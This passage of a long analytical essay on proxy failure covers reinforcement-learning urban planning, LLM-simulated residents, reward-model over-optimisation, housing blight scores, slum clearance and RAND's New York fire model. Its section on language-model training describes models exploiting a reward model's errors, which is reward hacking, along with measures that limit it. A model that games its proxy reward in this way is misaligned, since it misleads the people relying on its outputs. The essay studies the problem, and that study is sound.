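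This comparison favours the agent because it had trained on these two scores over more than a million plans. The planners relied on experience and "subjective intuition", as Zheng and colleagues write in the supplement to *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*. In a test that went beyond the two scores, a hundred trained designers compared ten pairs of plans without knowing which came from a person. They strongly preferred the agent's plan in two pairs, by 76 votes to 24 and 85 to 15, and had no clear preference in most of the others. However, they were judging drawings and would not have to live in the communities.

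In the Huilongguan test, Zheng and colleagues kept the existing roads, homes and parks and treated everything else as vacant land. An existing market or workshop therefore had no value in the model, and removing it carried no penalty. Residents could have said which of these places they used and what for. They might also have known that the nearest school was across a railway line, which a straight-line distance ignores.

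Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that real planning must deal with land ownership, rights of way, segregation and gentrification, and argue that their method can incorporate many practical rules. *Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds building density, transit capacity and the feasibility of building in developed areas to the list of omissions. A later system can include each of these factors, but only after somebody has noticed that it is missing and found data on it.

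The agent cannot determine how much each aim matters, so people still have to choose between the neighbourhoods it plans. When Zheng and colleagues asked for more facilities and gave service more weight, the plan scored 0.71 on service and 0.60 on ecology. When they asked for more parks and gave service less weight, it scored 0.43 on service and 0.89 on ecology.

### Simulated residents and real ones

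Some later systems use language models to play the residents. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) describes an example by Zhou and colleagues, in which simulated residents with different daily needs discuss how to allocate land. In *LiPUP-MA* (2024, revised 2026), by Ni, Wang and colleagues, 300 simulated residents live in the planned neighbourhood for a day and comment on specific places and journeys. A planning agent revises the layout in response, and the cycle repeats.

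Ni and colleagues also tested Zheng and colleagues' method by measuring how far the simulated residents travelled. These are the results for a district of Berlin:

| Plan | Service | Ecology | Average trip (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.54 | 652 |
| Zheng and colleagues' method | 0.47 | 0.57 | 656 |
| Ni and colleagues' method, third cycle | 0.64 | 0.80 | 564 |

Zheng and colleagues' method raised the service score by about a third, but trips were no shorter. One possible reason is the 500-metre cut-off, which means that moving a shop from 510 metres away to 490 improves the score but moving it from 900 to 510 doesn't. Another is that residents may not use the nearest shop. In the Beijing neighbourhood that Ni and colleagues studied, the same method shortened trips from 448 metres to 423. They simulated only one day for each plan and didn't repeat it, so small differences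 may be due to chance.

Simulated residents are themselves a proxy for real ones. Ni and colleagues checked the language model's satisfaction scores against those of three members of their team, and the two sets agreed 86% of the time. However, the team members were also judging simulated experiences, so their agreement doesn't show that real Berliners would be satisfied. In *Spatial-Knowledge-Graph-Grounded LLM Agents for Neighborhood Livability Evaluation* (2026), nine simulated adults spent a week in a Chinese neighbourhood. Most residential areas in China have a parcel collection point, but the map data didn't show any, so the simulation lacked something every real resident would have known.

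Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, compared eight language models with 843 Americans who had answered questions about affordable housing. Support usually falls when a proposed development is an eighth of a mile from home instead of two miles. Among the human respondents, it fell 0.285 points more for homeowners than for renters, on a four-point scale. The best model came close, at 0.242. But within groups of the same party and housing status, that model's answers typically had only about a tenth of the variance of the human answers. The model also understated the difference between owners and renters among Republicans and exaggerated it among independents.

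The models were small (7 to 14 billion parameters), and the best models of late 2026 might do better. But a model can get an average right and still leave out unusual residents, who are often the people a planner most needs to hear from. In the bus example, a simulated public like this could easily omit the 20 people who stopped travelling.

Two other studies start with real people. For *Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 92 residents of one urban community for two hours each so that language models could simulate them. The interviews capture some local knowledge, but only what the residents thought to mention. In *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) used AI to inform people instead of replacing them. Two hundred participants learned about a street redesign,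 discussed it with two chatbots, voted, and could submit their own proposals. Those who saw the plans in an immersive video remembered more and mentioned the project's beneficiaries more often. The participants were recruited online to play citizens of a fictional city, so they could not report how they used the real street.

### Over-optimising a model of human preferences

The most precise measurements of proxy failure come from language-model training. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict these preferences, and optimise a language model to score well with it. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement.

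Asking people often enough to trace the whole course of a failure would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised language models against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

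The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The simplest method of optimisation is best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-*n* follows *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000 and then successfully predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with *β* log *d* in place of *βd*.

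Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at nearly the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. In the traffic task, by contrast, larger networks did more harm. Perhaps the larger traffic networks found a strategy that smaller ones could not, whereas both language models could already exploit the reward model's errors.

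Some newer training methods learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimisation also occurs with these methods, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits it well. Correcting for the length of answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

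Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far it is worth optimising with a given amount of data. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of *n* random answers is roughly √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above average. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, so no method can use them to do much better than finding the best of 2*M*. The maximum gain therefore grows only with √(log *M*), and going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by about 40%.

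Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. They recommend letting the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. If it grows more slowly, developers miss possible improvements, and if it grows faster, they risk over-optimising. This work, too, treats the gold model's ratings as full value, so if that model overrates flattery, flattery counts as quality.

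### Limits on optimisation

The simplest way to limit optimisation is to stop early. Developers of language models often subtract a penalty from the proxy reward that grows with the model's KL divergence from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty did little more than early stopping does. It made the gold score level off sooner, but didn't improve it at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that other training settings might give a different result. Stopping at the peak also requires knowing the gold score, which nobody has outside a simulation.

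*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a stopping rule that needs less information. Each policy is a point in a many-sided solid, whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. An objective is a direction in this space. If the proxy and the true objective point 30° apart, moving in the proxy's direction also improves the true objective. But when the policy reaches a face of the solid, it must slide along that face, which may lead away from the true objective. A designer who knows that the two directions are at most 30° apart can safely continue while the direction of travel is within 60° of the proxy's, because the direction of travel is then at most 90° from the true objective's, and the true objective cannot fall.

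In simulated decision problems, this rule prevented proxy failure every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of problem. This happens because the rule stops optimisation as soon as some objective within the permitted angle might decrease, even if the true objective would have kept improving. The rule also requires a reliable limit on the angle, which is hard to obtain for a value that nobody has identified.

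*Correlated Proxies* tests a penalty for straying from known behaviour that compares how often the new and familiar policies get into each situation. The usual penalty compares what the two policies do in the same situation, so a driver who brakes slightly more than normal at every moment may look nearly ordinary and still end up stopped on the slip road. The tested penalty also uses the chi-squared divergence, which grows sharply when rare events become common. If cars normally spend 1% of their time stopped and a new policy raises that to 50%, the KL divergence is 1.6 and the chi-squared divergence is about 24.

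This penalty comes with a guarantee that depends on *r*, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the familiar policy. The proxy has a part that moves with the true reward and an unrelated remainder. The new policy can raise the proxy through the remainder alone, but its chi-squared divergence from the familiar policy, *χ*², limits how much. If the proxy rises by *g* standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least (*g* − √((1 − *r*²)*χ*²))/*r* of its own standard deviations. With *r* = 0.8 and *χ*² = 1, any proxy gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees an improvement in the true reward. With *χ*² = 4, the gain must exceed 1.2.

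In tests on Pan and colleagues' tasks, penalties based on how often situations arise gave better true scores in every environment. The chi-squared version was also less sensitive than the KL version to the strength of the penalty. Both versions discourage improvements that require very different behaviour, and both need a familiar policy that is already acceptable. If the existing bus timetable leaves some people stranded, a new one that stays close to it probably will too.

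Distance from familiar behaviour has been less useful for detecting harmful agents. Pan and colleagues tested several detectors based on it, and each did poorly on at least one task, giving a harmful agent a higher suspicion score than a harmless one less than 60% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%.

Another option is to train several reward models and act cautiously when they disagree. Suppose five models give one answer scores of 9, 9, 8, 9 and 2, and all give another answer 7. The first has the higher average, 7.4, but a system that ranks answers by their lowest score chooses the second. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Coste and colleagues (2024) as evidence that sets of reward models can reduce over-optimisation. Developers have to train and run several models, and the system rejects some good answers because one model misjudges them. The method also depends on the models making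 different mistakes. If all five learned from people who never take the bus, they may all give a bad bus timetable a high score.

Cross and colleagues recommend quantilisers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser chooses at random from the top fraction *q* of the available actions. The following invented example has 1,000 timetables of the kind planners ordinarily produce. Of these, 998 are sound, with full values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the proxy ranks them correctly. The other two are disasters worth −1,000 each, but an error in the proxy puts them at the top.

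| Top timetables to choose from | Chance of disaster | Average full value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | −1,000 |
| 10 | 20% | −120 |
| 100 | 2% | 73 |
| 200 | 1% | 79 |
| 500 | 0.4% | 71 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 48 |

Choosing at random from the top 200 works best of the options in the table. If the proxy had no errors, this method would average about 90, while taking the top timetable would give 100, so protecting against proxy errors lowers the average by about 10. The best cut-off depends on how common and how bad the disasters are, which the designer usually doesn't know. The risk also accumulates over repeated choices. An operator who makes a new random choice every day, each with a 1% chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of at least one disaster in 100 days.

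Quantilisers work only if disasters are rare among the ordinary options. At the railway junction with two switches, one of the four possible settings causes a crash, so a quantiliser that picks at random from the top-scoring half crashes the trains half the time. Quantilisers also do little about an omission that affects nearly every high-scoring option. If all the fast timetables skip the stop at the foot of the icy hill, picking one of them at random won't restore the stop.

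## Archival evidence on housing scores and slum clearance

American planners scored neighbourhoods by hand decades before software did. From the 1940s to the 1960s, they added up points for faults such as missing toilets, low rents and nearby factories to get a single number for a home, a block or a district. Their reports usually include the formulas and often the scores, so anyone can redo the sums, but they include much less about what officials did with the results.

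### Penalty points for bad housing

In the 1930s, city health departments commonly inspected housing only when somebody complained. The American Public Health Association wanted them to inspect whole areas systematically, and its housing committee devised a scoring method to guide them. *An Appraisal Technique for Urban Problem Areas* (Twichell and Solow, 1942) describes the method. Inspectors visited each home and recorded facts, such as whether the household shared a toilet and how many people lived in each room. Office staff then gave penalty points for each departure from the committee's standard. Inspectors did not rate the homes because the committee feared that doing so would bias their reports.

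By 1945, a single fault could carry a penalty of 1 to 30 points, with 20 or more for extreme threats to health or safety. According to *Blighted Ambitions* (Craghead, 2020), a history of the term "blight" in American planning, the method graded housing from A to E, where C meant extensive blight and E meant a slum.

Inspectors could not check everything that makes a home healthy, so the committee chose a few "index facts" to represent the rest. A private indoor toilet matters in itself, but the committee also assumed that homes without one tended to have other faults. It likewise treated shops and factories among homes as both a possible nuisance and a sign of a poor area.

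In one Connecticut slum block of 131 homes, over three-quarters needed major structural repairs, 78% had no bath on the premises, and half had reported infestations, especially of rats. The local housing authority studied the block further and then demolished it. The survey may have influenced that decision, but the block was in one of the city's best-known slums, so the authority might have cleared it anyway.

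A second survey covered 849 homes in a central district of mixed housing and businesses. Twichell, Emery and Solow (1942), in *An Appraisal Technique for Urban Problem Areas*, divided 14 of its blocks into three groups, which averaged 29, 53 and 81 penalty points per home for physical condition. They doubted that anything short of complete demolition would help the worst group, where every building was in serious disrepair. The best group needed only repairs and a few demolitions, but its blocks were scattered among the worst ones, between a railway and the main business street. Twichell and colleagues judged the whole area unsuitable for housing in the long run, so a family could lose a sound house because of its surroundings.

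The survey recorded race but did not count it in the score. The median physical penalty was 67 points for Black families' homes and 34 for white families'. Among homes that rented for $20 to $25 a month, the medians were 63 and 24, so Black tenants paid similar rent for much worse housing. Twichell and colleagues called for new low-rent housing for Black tenants, but the same figures could support demolishing the homes they already had. By the survey's estimate, 80% of the district's Black families lived in homes for which demolition might be the only remedy.

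### Nine indices in Portland

Portland, Oregon, used a quicker method to score all 61 of its census tracts. *A Portland Residential Blight Analysis*, by the Portland City Planning Commission and Portland Development Commission (dated 1960–61 in the City of Portland Archives' *Census Tract Blight Analysis*), relied mostly on existing records. The staff listed 48 possible measures, judged 22 of them useful, and could readily get data for 12. They then dropped three of the 12. They dropped traffic accidents because these followed the main through roads, and renting because it was common in good apartment districts as well as poor ones. They dropped tuberculosis because it was concentrated in one small area and almost uniform elsewhere, so it could not help rank the other tracts.

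Each of the nine remaining indices gave a tract penalty points, and the total was their sum. These are the scores for three tracts:

| Index | Maximum | Tract 22 | Tract 38 | Tract 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilapidated homes | 20 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Homes built before 1920 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Low house values | 17.5 | 17.5 | 7 | 10.5 |
| Homes mixed with business and industry | 20 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
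| Lack of parks | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Crime | 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Low rents | 12.5 | 12.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Low family incomes | 12.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Crowding | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| **Total** | **120** | **116** | **42** | **42.5** |

Tract 22 had the highest total of any tract with complete data. At least a quarter of its homes were dilapidated, at least 80% dated from before 1920, and at least 30% of its single-family houses were worth less than $5,000, so it got the maximum of 52.5 points for its buildings. It also got all 32.5 points for rents, incomes and crowding. For example, at least 62% of its families earned under $3,000 a year. The other 31 points came from its surroundings. Three staff members each judged from maps how far business and industry were mixed with housing, and their scores averaged 18 out of 20. The tract had between 1 and 2 acres of park per thousand people,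 which added 3 points, and its crime rate added 10.

Tract 22 received the maximum dilapidation score of 20, although up to three-quarters of its homes may not have been dilapidated. A tract in which every home was dilapidated would have received the same score. The staff had set the bands so that roughly ten tracts fell into each, which meant about ten would get the maximum regardless of the overall condition of Portland's housing. A high total therefore showed that a tract's housing was worse than the rest of the city's, not that its homes were unfit to live in.

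Low house values, rents and incomes could together add 42.5 points, more than twice as many as dilapidation. The index counted low rent as a fault, though it may be what a tenant with little money values most about a neighbourhood. Tract 39 had almost no dilapidated homes and few old ones, yet it scored slightly worse than tract 38, partly because it got the maximum penalty for low rents. The rent figures came from the 1950 census, when rent controls and wartime housing projects kept some rents down. The staff knew this but had no time to correct for it.

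The weights also depended on how good the data were. The staff gave dilapidation 20 points partly because they thought the census measured it accurately. They limited parks to 5 points because their figures were crude. A tract that touched a park got credit for the whole park. Poorly measured features therefore counted for less, regardless of how much they mattered to residents.

The nine indices made Portland's housing legible, in Scott's sense, but recorded little about how people lived there. They did not include race, how long people had lived in a tract, whether they liked it, or whether their relatives lived nearby. A corner shop could raise a tract's penalty for mixed land use, but the index could not credit the tract for the shop's value to its customers.

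### Did the score lead to clearance?

The Portland analysis had two stated purposes: to give a quick picture of the city's housing needs and to help staff plan their time for a possible renewal programme. It does not recommend clearing any tract, but it reports very high scores in a band along the east bank of the Willamette River, from Fremont Street to Division Street. The band includes the area around Emanuel Hospital in Albina, then the centre of Black Portland. The city later levelled a 55.3-acre renewal area there, which had contained nearly 300 homes, so that the hospital could expand. According to Portland City Archives' *Emanuel Hospital Relocation Files*, further federal funding did not arrive and the land stood vacant for decades.

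The high scores and the clearance were in the same place, but that does not show that one led to the other. Some of the clearance plans were older than the score. In 1956, voters approved bonds for a coliseum in the oldest part of Albina, according to Oregon History Project's *Race and Progressive Resistance*. Emanuel Hospital also had its own reasons for wanting land. It told the city in 1962 that it wanted to expand through urban renewal, and the development commission ordered a feasibility report the next year, according to Prosper Portland's *Reconciliation Project Emanuel Hospital Urban Renewal Project History* (2017).

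A study of central Albina, also from 1962, is the most likely link between the tract scores and clearance. The Skanner's *North Williams Avenue with the Citizens' Fountain Lunch* quotes its conclusion that renewal, "largely clearance, appears to be the only solution" to the area's blight. The development commission contributed to both the study and the index, so its staff may well have had the scores in mind. But planners already thought they knew where the blight was. The staff who compiled the index acknowledged this and warned against choosing measures that would merely confirm it. A memo or grant application that relied on the tract totals would be better evidence of influence, though even that might show only that officials used the totals to support a decision they had already made.

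Discrimination could also produce a high score. In the 1930s, a federal agency graded neighbourhoods by mortgage risk on maps, and the lowest grade correlated strongly with Black and other minority communities. Craghead argues that these maps may have caused blight more than they defined it, because owners who could not borrow had less money for repairs. Gibson traces segregation and disinvestment in Albina. A surveyor who later counted dilapidated houses there would have recorded some of their effects as faults of the neighbourhood.

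Portland's planners soon linked scores to clearance more directly. The Portland City Planning Commission's *Techniques for Measuring Blight* (1965) rated buildings from excellent to bad using tax assessors' records, partly because the census did not distinguish finely enough between areas the city could rehabilitate and areas it would have to clear. By 1965, the hospital's plans were already under way.

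### Milwaukee's computer analysis

Milwaukee used a computer to score individual blocks, which are much smaller than tracts. Milwaukee Department of City Development's *Milwaukee's Community Renewal Program* (1964) compared several indices and called one of them, Index I, the "best measure" of housing quality. To calculate it, planners first converted each characteristic of a block into a T-score, which shows how far the block is from the city average. By convention, the average is 50 and each standard deviation is worth 10 points. In Milwaukee's index, higher meant worse. The formula was:

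*I* = (3 × dilapidation + 2 × deterioration + 2 × missing facilities + crowding + low rent + low house value) / 10

Suppose a block scores 70 for dilapidation, 60 for deterioration, 60 for missing facilities, and an average 50 for everything else. Its index is (210 + 120 + 120 + 150) / 10 = 60, which would have put it among the worst 400 of about 5,450 ranked blocks.

Rent and house value make up 20% of this index, whereas they and income make up about 35% of Portland's. Milwaukee's planners used rent and house value to represent things they had not surveyed, such as light, room size, and distance from schools and churches. They reasoned that people who have a choice pay more for homes they like better, and that enough homes were vacant by 1960 to give most families a choice. But the Connecticut survey shows that where discrimination limits people's choices, they may pay a high rent for a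 bad home, which makes the block look better than it is. The planners recognised that the relationship between price and condition might differ by race, but left that for later analysis.

The planners acknowledged that they had no independent measure of blight to test Index I against. The worst 5% of blocks on the index contained 60% of the city's dilapidated homes, but this was partly true by construction, because dilapidation was the most heavily weighted item. The planners still made a good case for using an index. Officials who look at separate statistics must combine them somehow, usually with weights they never state. Publishing the weights at least lets critics dispute them.

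Milwaukee's records give clearer evidence than Portland's that planners used housing scores. About 50 computer-printed maps of the worst-ranking blocks helped them decide which areas to treat. But the report lists other considerations, including market conditions, expressway schedules and whether a project would encourage private investment, so a bad score alone did not determine whether a block was treated.

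### Who decided what counted as blight

The Housing Act of 1937 funded public housing. The 1949 act also let cities use federal money to clear "blighted" areas and replace homes with stadiums or shopping centres. Congress did not define blight. Craghead argues that this gave local leaders, and the real-estate interests around them, wide discretion over which parts of a city to clear. Oakland's planners mapped the city's blighted areas in 1949, while its city council passed a resolution declaring that Oakland had no blight.

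A fixed scoring method could have limited this discretion. The health association's grade C was supposed to mean the same thing in every city, and the association's committee thought grade C areas might need much less than complete clearance. Residents of these areas could have used the score to argue against clearance, but many cities simplified or ignored the method.

Even this method reflected some prejudices about what a good neighbourhood looked like. According to Craghead, the photographs that the association published to illustrate the grades show stately old houses for B, and tenements and shops with very little visible decay for E. An inspector who learned from them might have mistaken a working-class street for an unhealthy one.

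### The North End and the West End of Boston

The writer Jane Jacobs reported a conflict between two sets of statistics in *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961). When she visited Boston's North End in 1959, she found repaired buildings, busy streets, and food shops and workshops among the homes. She telephoned a planner, who called it the city's worst slum and cited its 275 dwellings per acre of residential land. But his figures also showed low rates of delinquency, disease and infant mortality. The death rate was 8.8 per thousand, against 11.2 for the city, and rents were the lowest in Boston relative to income.

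The planning office already had some of the evidence that residents were doing well, and a different choice of statistics would have shown it. Portland's index would have penalised the North End for mixing homes and businesses, which Jacobs considered a strength. It would not have credited the neighbourhood for its low tuberculosis death rate, which the planner also mentioned, because Portland had dropped that measure. However, death rates also depend on residents' ages and backgrounds, so these figures do not establish that the neighbourhood kept people healthy. Jacobs recalled that the North End had been badly overcrowded 20 years earlier. Residents had since improved it, largely with their own money and labour, while banks refused to lend there.

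The city demolished most of the nearby West End shortly after the sociologist Herbert Gans lived there in 1957 and 1958. In *The Urban Villagers* (1962), he described a largely Italian-American, working-class community whose members relied heavily on relatives and friends nearby. Many of the apartments were well kept behind their shabby exteriors. Gans distinguished a slum, where the housing harms its residents, from a low-rent district that is merely old and cheap, and argued that most of the West End was the latter. He attributed the clearance partly to city leaders' desire for richer residents who would pay more tax and shop downtown, and not only to a misreading of the housing data.

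In *Grieving for a Lost Home* (1963), the psychologist Marc Fried used interviews with 250 women and 316 men, conducted about two years after they had left, to measure what residents had lost in the move. Among the women, 26% said they still felt sad or depressed about the move, and another 20% said they had felt that way for between six months and two years. Fried classed these 46% as having a fairly severe grief reaction or worse, and the figure for men was 38%. An index of dilapidation or crowding could not have predicted this grief, because it depended on how attached people were to the place. But more than half of each group did not report lasting grief, and without similar interviews of people who had moved by choice, one cannot tell how much of the sadness came from being forced out.

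These neighbourhoods are poor evidence of how often housing scores misled planners. Jacobs chose the North End because its reputation was so wrong, and the West End is famous because its clearance went so badly. Much less has been written about the demolished Connecticut block, where tenants may have been glad to leave rat-infested homes if they found better housing they could afford. To estimate how often a high score led to a bad decision, a researcher would need to follow the residents of every high-scoring district in a city, whether or not officials cleared it.

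It is also hard to say what would have happened without the scores. Craghead thinks American cities might well have undertaken urban renewal even if Congress had limited federal money to slums, though probably on a much smaller scale outside the old industrial cities. If planners in Albina had ignored the tract totals, a hospital would still have been asking for land, and a federal programme might still have paid for it.

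## The disputed case of New York's fire company closures

In the 1970s New York's fire department closed or moved dozens of fire companies while fire and abandonment emptied much of the South Bronx. Many writers blame a computer model for the destruction. In its summary of *The Fires*, a book by the journalist Joe Flood, Penguin Random House says that more than 600,000 people were displaced and blames a withdrawal of fire protection "all based on RAND's computer modeling systems". The department certainly used the model, but it is much less certain how much of the burning resulted from this.

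The model came from the New York City-RAND Institute, which the city and the RAND Corporation, a military research organisation, founded together at the end of the 1960s. According to *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004), fire alarms in the city rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while firefighting resources hardly changed. Some companies (a company is one vehicle and its crew) answered more than 8,000 alarms a year, or nearly one an hour. Kolesar worked on the project. Its researchers rode to fires, slept in firehouses and spent months cleaning up the department's punched cards. They began with an elaborate simulation but came to rely on a formula simple enough for a desk calculator when deciding how many companies each area needed.

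### From area and alarms to travel time

Walker (1975), in *The Deployment of Emergency Services*, gives the average distance from a fire to the nearest available company as

*D* = *k*√(*A*/(*M* − *b*))

where *A* is the area in square miles, *M* is the number of companies stationed there and *b* is the average number that are busy. To find *b*, the analyst multiplies the number of alarms per hour by the company-hours that each alarm takes up. The constant *k* is about 0.55 for fire engines. Each available company covers a patch of *A*/(*M* − *b*) square miles, and distances across a patch grow with the square root of its area. A district therefore needs four times as many available companies to halve the distance.

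A second formula converts distance *D*, in miles, into travel time in minutes. On trips of up to 0.38 miles, an engine is still accelerating, and the time is 2.10√*D*. On longer trips it reaches cruising speed, and the time is 0.65 + 1.70*D*. Walker warns that the distance formula ignores the exact location of firehouses and barriers such as rivers, and is good only for rough comparisons between areas.

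The analysts sorted neighbourhoods into seven hazard classes, from valuable commercial property to one- and two-storey wooden houses, and compared response times within each class. Thomson (2012), in *Fire Department Performance Management*, quotes their reasoning that the department could close a company in an area with "favorable response times" and still leave that area no worse off than other areas in the same hazard class.

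### How a busy district comes to have engines to spare

Consider two invented districts in the same hazard class, each covering four square miles. One has 12 engine companies and six alarms an hour. The other has four companies and one alarm every two hours. Each alarm occupies two engines for 15 minutes. With Walker's constants, the formulas give these results:

| District | Engines | Busy on average | Distance (miles) | Travel time (seconds) | Share of time busy |
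|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, now | 12 | 3 | 0.37 | 76 | 25% |
| Busy, after losing three | 9 | 3 | 0.45 | 85 | 33% |
| Quiet | 4 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 97 | 6% |

The two districts now average 87 seconds. The busy district could lose three engines and still be faster than that average, so under the evening-out rule it has three to spare. Its remaining crews would work a third harder, which the rule doesn't measure.

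The rule does not even keep response times as short as possible. Taking one engine from the busy district adds only 2.4 seconds to each response there, but with six alarms an hour, the added delay totals 14 seconds an hour. Taking one from the quiet district adds almost 10 seconds to each response but only 5 seconds an hour in total.

RAND's researchers understood this conflict. Walker's *An Approach to Solving Municipal Emergency Service Deployment Problems* (1974) describes a hypothetical city that must divide ten fire companies between two regions of about equal size, one with high demand and one with low. Total response time is lowest with eight companies in the high-demand region and two in the other. Placing five in each evens out coverage, but Walker concedes that crews in the high-demand region would then be overworked and slow to reach actual alarms while the others sat idle. Residents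 of the quiet region also pay taxes, however, and Walker thought they would not accept very long waits. Most departments compromise by putting more companies where there are more fires and guaranteeing a minimum everywhere. A later RAND model, described in Rider's *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* (1976), let officials choose any balance between minimising total response time and evening out coverage.

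In November 1972 the department disbanded six of its 375 companies and permanently moved seven others. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (1975), by members of the project, credits these and related changes with saving over $5 million a year and producing "a more equitable distribution" of companies. Walker calls the square-root formula the principal model behind the 1972 decision. More closures followed in 1974 and 1975.

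### The Wallaces' critique

Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who study the spread of disease in cities, obtained RAND's fire reports in 1973 and have criticized them ever since. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), an extract from their 1998 book, they object most to the choice of measure. The project judged the fire service by response time and by how often companies were available, not by deaths, injuries, damage, or the harm when one fire delays the response to the next. Companies stood close together in the South Bronx and in Brownsville, Brooklyn, because those places had many dangerous fires. Responses there were fast as a result, so companies there were marked for cuts. By Thomson's count, 27 of the 35 cuts of the 1970s were in the areas that most needed protection.

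RAND's measure of response time also ended when fire companies reached the alarm box. The Wallaces estimated that getting water on the fire takes another two to ten minutes, and longer in a crowded tenement than in a family house. In 1975 the department also cut engine crews from five firefighters to four and ladder crews from six to five. Response time would not reflect the effect of smaller crews after they arrived.

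Some of the Wallaces' objections concern the inputs. They report that RAND assumed two engines went to each alarm, when the standard until late 1974 was three. In the invented example, sending a third engine to every alarm would raise the average number busy from 3 to 4.5 and leave the district two engines to spare instead of three. They also found the hazard classes too coarse, since one class contained East Flatbush, Astoria and Riverdale, which differ in housing, density and special hazards such as oil tanks.

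Their weaker argument against averages is that about half of all areas will be worse off than average, which is true of almost any way to place fire companies. Their better argument is about the worst hours. If four alarms are in progress at once in the busy district, eight engines are out. With 12 companies, four engines remain and the wait at the next fire is about 95 seconds. With nine, one remains and the wait is about 150 seconds. The closures therefore add 9 seconds to the wait on average, but almost a minute when the district is under most strain. RAND calculated peak and off-peak hours separately, but it still averaged within each.

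The department had people who knew these neighbourhoods well. In 1970 Charles Kirby, the division chief for the South Bronx, reported that recently added companies would help handle much of the expected rise in fires and give the city time to deal with housing and sanitation. He wanted a senior fire officer to sit on every city agency that dealt with housing. Edward Ignall of RAND also had doubts. In a memo from 1972 or 1973, which the Wallaces quote, he proposed comparing damage records with response distances to find out what a minute of response time was worth, which was still unknown when the first closures went ahead.

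The Wallaces go much further, arguing that the cuts set off an epidemic of building fires, sped up the abandonment of housing and, by scattering communities, damaged public health for years. They also argue that officials wanted poor Black and Puerto Rican neighbourhoods to shrink. As evidence they cite RAND's correspondence with Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the presidential adviser who recommended "benign neglect" of racial issues in 1970, and a later proposal by the city's housing chief, Roger Starr, to hasten population decline in some areas and then cut services there. If that was the aim, the case is a poor example of proxy failure, because officials used the model to justify something they intended. But Starr made his proposal in 1976, after most of the closures, and letters between RAND and Moynihan don't show why the fire department chose particular companies.

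### The modellers' replies

The Wallaces took the dispute to the journal *Management Science* in 1980, where their *Rand-HUD Fire Models* questioned the modellers' "professional responsibility and competence". Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues answered in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* (1980) that the Wallaces were repeating old allegations in response to a paper by Chaiken that barely mentioned New York. The objection to their choice of paper is fair, but it doesn't address whether the allegations were true.

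Green and Kolesar give a fuller defence. The city was running out of money, and in 1974 the mayor's office asked for more closures. The models identified which closures would probably do the least harm. The firefighters' union and affected neighbourhoods sued, and the analysis helped the city win, much as standard cost-benefit methods had once protected the Army's engineers. Green and Kolesar acknowledge that response time was a "key proxy" and that "many other considerations, some overtly political" affected the decisions. The researchers had also proposed varying the number of companies on duty through the day to match the evening peak in fires, but the union defeated every version of the plan.

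The modellers have the stronger argument about travel times. Kolesar, Walker and Hausner timed real fire vehicles for *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* (1975) and found that time of day and region made little difference to average speed. The Wallaces point out that 11 of the 15 units in the experiment worked in Lower Manhattan, and that none was an engine company. However, similar experiments in several other cities produced similar curves. Even so, an accurate prediction of travel time does not measure how much housing will be lost because of a closure.

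In *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation*, Kolesar (2012) looks back on the project as an exemplary case of "high impact" and asks what made it so. Impact here means that an agency adopted the work, which is a proxy for whether the city was better off. Models can also get worse after they are adopted. When Green and Kolesar visited the department before their 2004 article, its analysts were still using a RAND program to choose which firehouses to close, but the program no longer weighted response times by the number of fires, and nobody there understood the old code well enough to restore the weighting.

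### Politics, money and arson

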